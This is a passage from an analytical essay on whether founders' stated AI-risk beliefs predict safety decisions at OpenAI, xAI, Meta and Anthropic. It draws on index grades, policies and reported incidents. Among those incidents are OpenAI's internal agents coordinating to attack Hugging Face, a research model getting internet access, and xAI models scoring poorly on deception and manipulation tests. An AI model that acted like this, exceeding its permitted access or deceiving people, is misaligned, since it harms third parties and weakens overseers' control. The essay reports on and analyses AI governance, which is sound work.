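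These three cases can't show how often founders' statements correctly predict what their companies do. Even if a researcher had picked three founders at random and found one clear success, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 1% to 91%. These founders were not a random selection, because two of the three cases are well known mainly for fatal accidents. The count also depends on judgment. Self-driving cars could supply one case or three, and a researcher would count Boyer as a failure instead of a success by scoring him on whether he entered business rather than on whether he observed the pause. To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to collect founders' statements up to a fixed date, write down what each one predicts, then follow every company, including the many that never have an accident.

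## OpenAI, xAI and Meta: founders' words and later safety decisions

The founders of OpenAI, xAI and Meta all stated their views on the dangers of AI before their companies made most of their safety decisions, so their statements can serve as forecasts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI developers on safety, collects many of these statements. Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and ten years later he put the chance of AI going bad at 10% to 20%. Sam Altman of OpenAI, in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, called superhuman AI a greater threat than an engineered virus, which he thought was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. His warnings have since become milder. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought the fear of an AI takeover was closer to hysteria.

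If a founder's alarm about AI predicts the company's caution, xAI should be the most careful of the three companies, followed by OpenAI and then Meta. xAI and OpenAI could reasonably swap places, because Altman's early warnings were as strong as Musk's, but Meta should still come last.

OpenAI had other worried founders. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist until 2024, said in a co-written 2023 announcement that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Musk co-chaired OpenAI at the start and left its board in February 2018.

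### What OpenAI's founders said they would do

Altman's 2015 proposals are more useful for prediction than his famous warning that year. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reprints a second post in which he asked governments to regulate superhuman AI. He suggested that, beyond a certain point, developers might have to work only on computers cut off from the internet, get human approval for each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. Galef reported that in June 2015 Altman said he would commit perhaps $100 billion to safety research if he were president.

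Altman kept asking for regulation for several years. In 2023 he urged senators to create a federal licensing system, but by 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. In between, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models. It endorsed an Illinois safety law in 2026. Predictions based on the 2015 post would have been right about OpenAI's lobbying in some years and wrong in others.

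The founders also gave a misleading impression of how open OpenAI would be. At its launch in December 2015, Musk said they wanted AI to be widespread. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, objected that if AI is very dangerous, sharing it widely is unlikely to make it safe. It compared the plan to preventing any country from monopolizing nuclear weapons by sending every household instructions for building one. Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman about the essay in January 2016, saying that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange eight years later, so outsiders in 2016 had only the public statements, which were a worse guide to its later secrecy than the private email.

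OpenAI was more candid in its 2018 Charter, where it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. It also promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, typically when that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI also said it had to be at the cutting edge, because advocacy alone would not be enough. A reader could therefore have predicted that OpenAI would race, and that it would stop only if it decided for itself that the conditions for stopping had been met.

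### Caution before and after OpenAI had rivals

The prediction about publishing came true within a year. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because people might use it for spam, fake news or impersonation. It released progressively larger versions over nine months while watching for misuse, and published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Still, no accident or regulator had forced it to wait, so the founders' beliefs probably contributed to the decision.

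OpenAI also lost very little by waiting, because it had no product based on GPT-2 and no customers who might leave. It was still able to spend about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. A year later it had strong competitors, and *The Washington Post* reported that it had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week. For GPT-5.5, released in 2026, the outside testers with the longest continuous access had between two and three weeks, according to OpenAI's answers to a Future of Life Institute survey. OpenAI also said it had finished the outside tests only after staff were already using the model widely.

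### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023 Sutskever and Jan Leike set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years.

In May 2024 *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. If the report was right, the promise was a poor guide to how OpenAI allocated resources, even though it was far more specific than an essay about danger. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

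The promise also covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of it. Outsiders could not check the allocation because OpenAI did not publish how it divided its computers among teams.

Other safety researchers left OpenAI during 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance, told *Fortune* that about half of the staff focused on long-term risks had gone. Sutskever started a new company, Safe Superintelligence, and said it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. He and Altman had worked at the same company under the same charter, and both had said they feared superintelligence, yet they made almost opposite decisions about products.

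OpenAI's non-profit has since committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI, with at least $1 billion due within a year of March 2026. That money may pay for valuable safety work, but it is weak evidence of how much OpenAI spends on the safety of its own models.

### The board crisis

Sutskever had more power than most worried employees because he sat on OpenAI's board. In November 2023, he and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned within days.

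The evidence is mixed on whether Altman's dismissal was a fight between safety and profit, as people often describe it. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had written the other directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying.

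Whatever the directors' motive, outsiders could infer less from OpenAI's structure after the crisis. The board had the power to dismiss the chief executive but could not use it against the wishes of the staff, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high price.

### The safeguards OpenAI removed

*Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) named two features of OpenAI's structure meant to keep its incentives in line with a good outcome. One was the Charter's promise to assist a rival instead of racing. The other was a limit on investors' returns, which OpenAI said would reduce the temptation to deploy something "potentially catastrophically dangerous". By May 2026, OpenAI had abandoned the limit and left the promise out of its new principles.

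OpenAI dropped its limit on investors' returns in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The non-profit kept about 26% of the stock and the right to appoint the directors. OpenAI had originally planned to end the non-profit's control, but changed course after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general also obtained a commitment that a safety committee could halt a release, and that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. State officials influenced these protections at least as much as the founders' beliefs did.

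The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the promise to stop competing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, notes that the new document instead describes OpenAI as "a much larger force in the world". OpenAI does write that it might at some point work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but unlike the old clause, this would not require it to stop competing.

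OpenAI left the clause out just as someone might have asked it to comply. In 2018 nobody was close to building artificial general intelligence, so the promise didn't require OpenAI to do anything. By 2026 Dario Amodei had been saying for some time that comparably powerful systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and his company, Anthropic, could plausibly claim to be safety-conscious.

Musk's $150 billion lawsuit didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises, because the jury found that he had sued too late. OpenAI argued that it needed far more money than a non-profit could raise, and that Musk had supported commercial structures while he was there. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported that the nine jurors in Oakland deliberated for less than two hours in May 2026 before the judge dismissed the case.

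### More talk of safety

OpenAI wrote about safety far more often as it grew. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted selected words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025.

| Year | "Safe" or "safety" | "Risk" | "Alignment" | "Ethics" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 30 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
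| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 57 | 0 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 37 | 1 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 40 | 7 |

These are raw counts, so they partly reflect how much OpenAI published. Publication volume can't fully explain them, though, because "alignment" appeared less often in 2024 than in 2022, while "safety" appeared more than ten times as often. The later articles also paired "safety" with words about committees, testing and compliance, which suggests that OpenAI was increasingly describing procedures.

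Wilfley and colleagues interpret the scarcity of "ethics" as a sign of ethics-washing, in which a company uses moral language to protect its reputation. The counts don't establish that, because someone who sincerely feared extinction would probably write "safety" much more often than "ethics". The researchers also did not compare the articles with what OpenAI did. OpenAI used "safety" most often in 2024, the year it dissolved the superalignment team and lost many of its safety researchers.

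Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings and found that the one for 2024 no longer mentioned safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, links the deletion to the company's restructuring. Someone who measured OpenAI's concern for safety by counting how often it used the word would have reached opposite conclusions from its website and its tax filings.

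### Belief or incident: the pauses of 2026

In June 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Other companies made similar statements, but no company offered to stop first. The Future of Life Institute points out that these statements depended on several well-resourced developers stopping together under terms they could verify.

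OpenAI did pause on its own later that year, but only after its systems had got out of control. In July, AI agents that it was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had communicated and cooperated before the attack, and that members of Congress demanded urgent action after it. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on August 18 a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

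In November OpenAI described its new rules in a post called *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must write a *safety case*, an evidence-backed argument that a model is safe enough. The company reviews each model before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release.

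The incidents explain the timing of these decisions much better than the founders' beliefs do. Altman suggested cutting advanced AI off from the internet in 2015, but OpenAI adopted the rule for its frontier training only after a model got online in 2026. A reader of his post could have guessed what the new rules would contain, but not that OpenAI would take eleven years to adopt them. Similarly, Uber put a second person back in its test cars only after one of the cars had killed someone.

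Belief may still have affected how strongly OpenAI reacted. A company whose leaders thought loss of control was science fiction might have repaired the network and resumed work the same day. But pressure from Washington could also have strengthened the reaction. The government was already intervening in releases. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI had first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. GPT-2 is still the only clear case in which OpenAI held back a model before anything had gone wrong and without outside pressure.

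### Musk's warnings and xAI's releases

In March 2023, about two weeks after incorporating xAI, Musk signed an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. A pause would have held back the companies he was about to compete with, so signing required no sacrifice from him. His support for SB 1047 the next year is somewhat better evidence of his concern about safety, because the bill could have applied to xAI.

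Musk also had a theory of what would make AI safe. When he launched xAI, he said the best approach he could think of was to build an AI that wanted to understand the universe, because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. He thought training a model to be politically correct was dangerous because it taught the model to lie. These views suggested that xAI would place fewer restrictions on its chatbot, Grok, than its rivals placed on theirs.

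xAI advertised that Grok would answer questions other systems refused. In July 2025 it instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Grok soon posted praise of Hitler on X, Musk's social network. The company deleted the posts, apologized and blamed a faulty update. It released its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts appeared. Around the start of 2026, users used Grok to produce large numbers of sexualized images of real people, including children. X first limited the feature to paying customers, then blocked more of the images after regulators opened investigations. CNN reported that Musk had pushed back against restrictions on Grok.

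xAI was also late to publish its safety rules. It had promised a framework under an international agreement, produced a draft in February 2025, missed its own deadline for the final version in May and published it in August. The report on Grok 4's safety tests came out the same day, six weeks after the model. The framework allowed xAI to release a model that lied in up to half the cases on one test of honesty. Grok 4.1 did worse than Grok 4 on tests of both deception and manipulation, and xAI released it anyway.

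xAI, now called SpaceXAI after its merger with SpaceX, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. Jimmy Ba, who had led its safety work, had left by then, along with the other co-founders. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and for the first time the company did not answer the institute's survey.

Altman could say that investors, staff and a non-profit board have limited what he can do. Musk can't easily make that excuse, because nobody at xAI has had the power to overrule him. Competition is a better excuse, since xAI started years after OpenAI and had to catch up, and careful testing would have slowed it down. Musk may also fear a distant superintelligence but not regard offensive posts or fake images as the same kind of problem. That would explain the incidents, but not why a man who thinks AI could kill everyone has so few people working on preventing it.

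### Zuckerberg's case for open weights

Zuckerberg said less about danger than Musk or Altman did, and more about what his company would release. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), he argued that publishing a model's weights would make AI safer because outsiders could inspect the model and find its faults, and no single company or government would control the technology. He also argued that large institutions with more computing power could use the technology to defend against small groups that misused it, and that hostile states would probably steal the weights of closed models anyway.

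The essay also discussed money openly. Meta makes its money from advertising, so giving its models away did not reduce its revenue as it would have reduced OpenAI's.

The main objection to publishing weights is that a company can't take them back. Anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, and if someone later discovers that the model helps with building a weapon, the developer can't switch it off. Open models may also behave worse even without tampering. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst in a new tracker of how AI models act as autonomous agents. Zuckerberg accepted part of the objection in a 2024 interview, saying that worries about bioweapons made "a lot of sense", though he described AI deception as a longer-term, theoretical risk.

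Meta released the weights of its largest model on the day the essay appeared, and those of two Llama 4 models in April 2025. It held back the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, reportedly because its performance was disappointing. Zuckerberg then changed his position, writing in *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, in 2026 without public weights.

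Zuckerberg's statements therefore predicted Meta's release decisions rather well, before and after he changed his mind. He was writing about the exact decision, as Stockton Rush was when he wrote about certification, and he controls a majority of Meta's votes. But we can't tell from his statements why he closed the weights. He may have become more worried about misuse, or he may have decided that a model this expensive was too valuable to give to competitors.

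Meta's other practices also improved, possibly partly because of an executive it hired. Alexandr Wang, who became head of its superintelligence work in 2025, had recently co-written a paper warning that such systems could help people engineer bioweapons. Meta has since published a fuller safety framework and a long report on Muse Spark's risks. Its record on harm that has already happened is much worse. One of the institute's reviewers called the company "notorious" for problems with children's safety and cited a $375 million jury finding against it.

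### The same decisions side by side

The institute's July 2026 index is the latest independent comparison of all three companies. Seven outside experts graded them using evidence collected up to June 3, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's pauses or Grok 4.5.

| | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model examined | GPT-5.5 | Muse Spark | Grok 4.1 |
| Testing before release | Biological, cyber, AI research and deception tests | Biological, cyber and loss-of-control tests | Biological, cyber and honesty tests, but none on AI research |
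| Safety staff and their authority | An advisory group that leaders can overrule | A director of alignment and risk, but no stated board power over releases | No evidence of a meaningful team |
| Grade for published framework | C+ | C− | D |
| Outside testers before release | Several, including British and American government institutes | Several private firms | None disclosed |
| Overall grade | C | D+ | F |

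The comparison is slightly unfair to xAI, because Grok 4.1 was about five months older than the other two models. Some of the differences are also smaller than they look. Wang used to run Scale AI, one of Meta's outside testers, and Meta owns almost half of it. All three frameworks let the company decide what counts as too dangerous, and both OpenAI and Meta have weakened earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

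The index relies mainly on what companies disclose, as the White House commitments scores did, so a secretive company could be safer than its grade suggests. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so founders' warnings raise the grades they are supposed to predict. The effect must be small, because OpenAI still ranks first and xAI last of the three when the whole category containing this indicator is excluded. The institute also has no obvious reason to be harsh on xAI, since it received $10 million from Musk in 2015.

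### How well alarm matched conduct

With Musk ranked as the most alarmed founder, the prediction was that xAI would do better than both OpenAI and Meta, and that OpenAI would do better than Meta. Only the prediction about OpenAI and Meta was right. Ranking Altman above Musk makes two of the three predictions right, but tossing a coin for each pair would get 1.5 right on average.

The score also depends on when one looks. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* reports that Meta was the only one of six companies to fail outright in the institute's first index, in 2024. In the winter 2025 edition, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth, so Meta was still the worst of the three, as the founders' statements would suggest. By July 2026, Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh, although Musk was still warning that AI could kill everyone and had told jurors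 so that spring.

Alarm does better when the comparison includes more companies. The founders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also warned of catastrophe, while Arthur Mensch, who co-founded the French developer Mistral, says such warnings are often "distraction tactics". That makes four companies with alarmed founders and two without. Pairing each of the four with each of the two gives eight comparisons, and the company with the alarmed founder has the higher numerical score in seven of them. (One of the seven is close: xAI and Mistral both received an F, but xAI scored 0.65 and Mistral 0.33.) The exception is xAI's comparison with Meta. If alarm and scores were unrelated, a result at least this good would still occur about two times in 15, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. The experts who wrote the grades also care about extinction, as the alarmed founders do, and may reward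 companies that share their priorities. (The index's other three companies are Chinese, and their leaders say much less in public about these risks.)

The exception, xAI, counts against the idea that founders' beliefs matter most where founders have the most power. Musk was the most alarmed founder and had almost nobody to answer to, whereas Hassabis had to answer to Google and Altman had to keep his investors and staff. Yet xAI received the lowest grade of any company whose founder had warned about AI.

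## Anthropic: a company founded on a stated concern for safety

Anthropic is the strongest available test of whether founders' stated worldviews predict a company's safety decisions, because its founders set out their beliefs in detail and hired people who shared them. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, started the company in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had a safety team before it had a product, and that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Many were also effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers.

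### What the founders said they would do

When Anthropic announced its first $124 million of funding in May 2021, Dario Amodei said the company would do the research needed to make AI systems more capable and general as well as more reliable. Building powerful AI was therefore part of the plan from the start.

In a March 2023 essay on its core views, Anthropic argued that safety researchers need to work with the most capable models, but also said it did not want to speed up AI progress. It had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic may have given up the chance to be first. But in a fundraising document that TechCrunch described in April 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch.

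The founders were specific about some dangers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) records that Amodei warned Congress in 2023 that within two to three years, AI could help people create bioweapons. He and three other founders also signed a one-sentence statement that year on the risk of extinction from AI.

A reader in 2023 could therefore have predicted that Anthropic would take unusual care over the dangers its founders had described, and that it would raise whatever money it needed to stay among the leading AI developers. The essays gave little basis for predicting what it would do when it couldn't do both.

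Amodei thinks the race to the top reconciles the two aims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that the phrase means setting an example that competition pushes rivals to copy, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages rivals to do the same. He thinks setting an example isn't worth encouraging that race if the practices rivals copy are still inadequate.

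Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose its directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees have no financial stake in the company and would eventually elect a majority of the board, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A critique summarized in *What could be more topical on the EAF* calls the trust and the board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. Outsiders could judge this critique better if the trustees and the managers ever disagreed publicly about a release.

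By November 2026 Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees. Its shares began trading on November 19 and closed that day at a price that valued the company at about $1.76 trillion, though its value soon fell closer to $1 trillion. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. Hiring is one of the main ways founders' ideas last, and a company this large can't recruit mainly from a small community of researchers worried about AI safety.

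### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels, loosely based on the ones laboratories use for dangerous germs, and gave each level its own safeguards. Staff would test a model at intervals during training for abilities that belonged to the next level, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back any model with such abilities until that level's safeguards were ready.

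The promise was much more specific than an essay about danger, and keeping it could have been very expensive. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter third-level safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help with such weapons. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic released the model. It announced no pause under the policy before it changed the promise.

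Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

The new version relies more on published risk reports and on a roadmap of safety goals. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, who earn rewards for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. This is real safety work, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and missing the goal would not have required it to stop training any model.

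Critics regard the change as a broken promise. The old commitment mattered most in the situation Kaplan described, because a company loses much less by stopping when its rivals stop too. Kaplan may be right that a lone pause would have achieved little, but that was also true in 2023, when Anthropic already had rivals.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) implied that the company would pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. The founders' arguments for staying at the frontier gave some reason to doubt this from the beginning, because a company that pauses alone can lose the position its strategy depends on. Specific statements usually predict behavior better than general ones, but here the founders' general belief was the better guide because Anthropic could rewrite the specific promise.

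### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

In October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the company's response to the criticism missed the point, and he listed nine reasons he doubted its commitment to safety. Amodei replied on October 21 with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. Mowshowitz gives both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

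The last two columns of each table are matters of judgment. "Earlier writing" includes the founders' essays, policies and public testimony.

| Calvin's list | Amodei's reply | Cost to Anthropic | Did earlier writing predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips | Ordinary business | Investment for profit | Yes |
| Computing deals worth $500 billion | Ordinary business | Investment for profit | Yes |
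| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business | Investment for profit | Partly |
| Heavy spending of computing power on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business | Investment for profit | Partly |
| RSP version 3 | Needed for flexibility | Avoids the cost of a pause | Partly |
| A weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use | Needed for flexibility | Avoids the cost of stricter rules | No |
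| A letter to Congress blaming hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration | Could have been handled better | Reputation | No |
| A comment that "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have been handled better | Reputation | Yes |
| A draft federal bill overriding parts of state law | Could have been handled better | Reputation | No |

| Amodei's list | Cost to Anthropic | Did earlier writing predict it? |
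|---|---|---|
| Support for SB 53, California's AI safety law | Political risk | Yes |
| Strict biological safeguards | Lost customers | Yes |
| Holding back Mythos-class models from February to June | Part of its lead over rivals | Partly |
| An essay on AI policy | Very little | Yes |
| The clash with the Department of War | Government business | Yes |
| Support for controls on chip exports | Little | Yes |
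| Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China | Lost sales | Yes |
| Long risk reports and descriptions of its models | Staff time and embarrassment | Yes |
| A 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund | Very high | Partly |

Three items on Amodei's list required little sacrifice. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI policy to rousing Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, and publishing that comparison required no sacrifice. Export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so a founder who cared only about profit might support them. The risk reports take work, but they attract researchers and customers who value openness.

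The decision to hold back Mythos is better evidence of concern for safety. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. Before then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay therefore gave defenders a head start of some months, but it could not prevent others from soon gaining a similar ability.

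The founders' writing gave readers reason to expect some caution about dangerous models, but not a four-month wait over cyberattacks. It predicted the biological safeguards much more precisely. Amodei had warned about bioweapons for three years, and he says Anthropic has since seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models to make them. The safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and rivals sometimes cite that strictness to promote their own products.

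Anthropic's clash with the Department of War also followed from published views. In early 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government labeled it a supply chain risk. Amodei had written in his January essay that democracies must not conduct mass surveillance at home. But Anthropic refused only some military work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), it is one of several companies that once banned military applications and gradually reversed that policy.

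Anthropic's positions on SB 53 and export controls were just as predictable. Its founders had long favored rules that make developers disclose their risks, and Semafor lists transparency laws and limits on selling chips to China among the proposals in Amodei's January essay. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular and supporting it was politically dangerous. The stock contribution cost far more, but whether it counts as spending on safety depends on what the fund pays for.

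Calvin's first four items show a company trying to stay ahead. Amodei called them ordinary business and pointed out that they came before his call for a slower pace. The founders' belief in leading the field predicted these items well, but using AI to accelerate the company's own research conflicted with their 2023 wish not to speed up AI progress.

The leaked bill was harder to foresee. In 2025 Amodei had publicly fought a proposal to block state AI laws without any federal law to replace them, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that he differed from the rest of the industry in calling for mandatory government vetting of advanced models. The draft did include federal rules, so it wasn't a complete reversal, but Calvin thought the bill would make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous release. Amodei's November essay was closer to his earlier position, arguing that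 a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further.

Amodei says his list far outweighs Calvin's, but there is no common scale for comparing a computing deal with a delayed release. Both men also chose their examples to make a case. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's decisions came at substantial cost, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

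### A call to slow down and what followed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve AI's capabilities more slowly. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind because AI was advancing drastically faster by helping to build its successors, at Anthropic as well as elsewhere, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

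He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to more outside inspection. The essay did not promise that the company would slow down at once, though someone who read only the headline might have expected that. A careful reader would have predicted more inspection and continued development, at least until other companies agreed to limits.

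METR, the independent evaluator that Benton later joined, was already doing some inspection at Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, its staff examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), the assessment's main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

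Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests, METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

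METR's finding contradicts the 2023 statement that Anthropic didn't want to speed up AI progress. Anthropic has put large amounts of computing power into accelerating AI research, and the research has accelerated. But the finding doesn't show that Anthropic ignored Amodei's call. METR compared a whole year with an earlier period, and most of that year came before his essay, so the result can't show whether development slowed after September 12. Amodei had also named the acceleration as his first reason for concern.

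Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that could accelerate other developers. A company worried about a race would have good reason to do this, but so would one that only wanted to protect its lead. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That figure would have been among the most direct evidence of how much the company's concern for safety affects its spending.

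Anthropic's public account of the acceleration was also more reassuring than its private one. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had passed that figure, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

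In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on November 10 the company said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had revised its RSP to remove the promise that might have made such a finding a reason to stop.

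### The delayed training run

In a follow-up essay on November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei was prepared to extend it. Delaying training until security was ready is close to what Anthropic had promised in its original RSP. The company had since dropped that general promise, so this delay was voluntary.

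Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period of 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make future models more capable. The aim is to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next one. Amodei wants a law that would initially make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's own rule requires.

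Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and favors a pause. Its model gives these median delays:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
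| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The same model suggests that the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continued during the delay, so the later run can use better methods.

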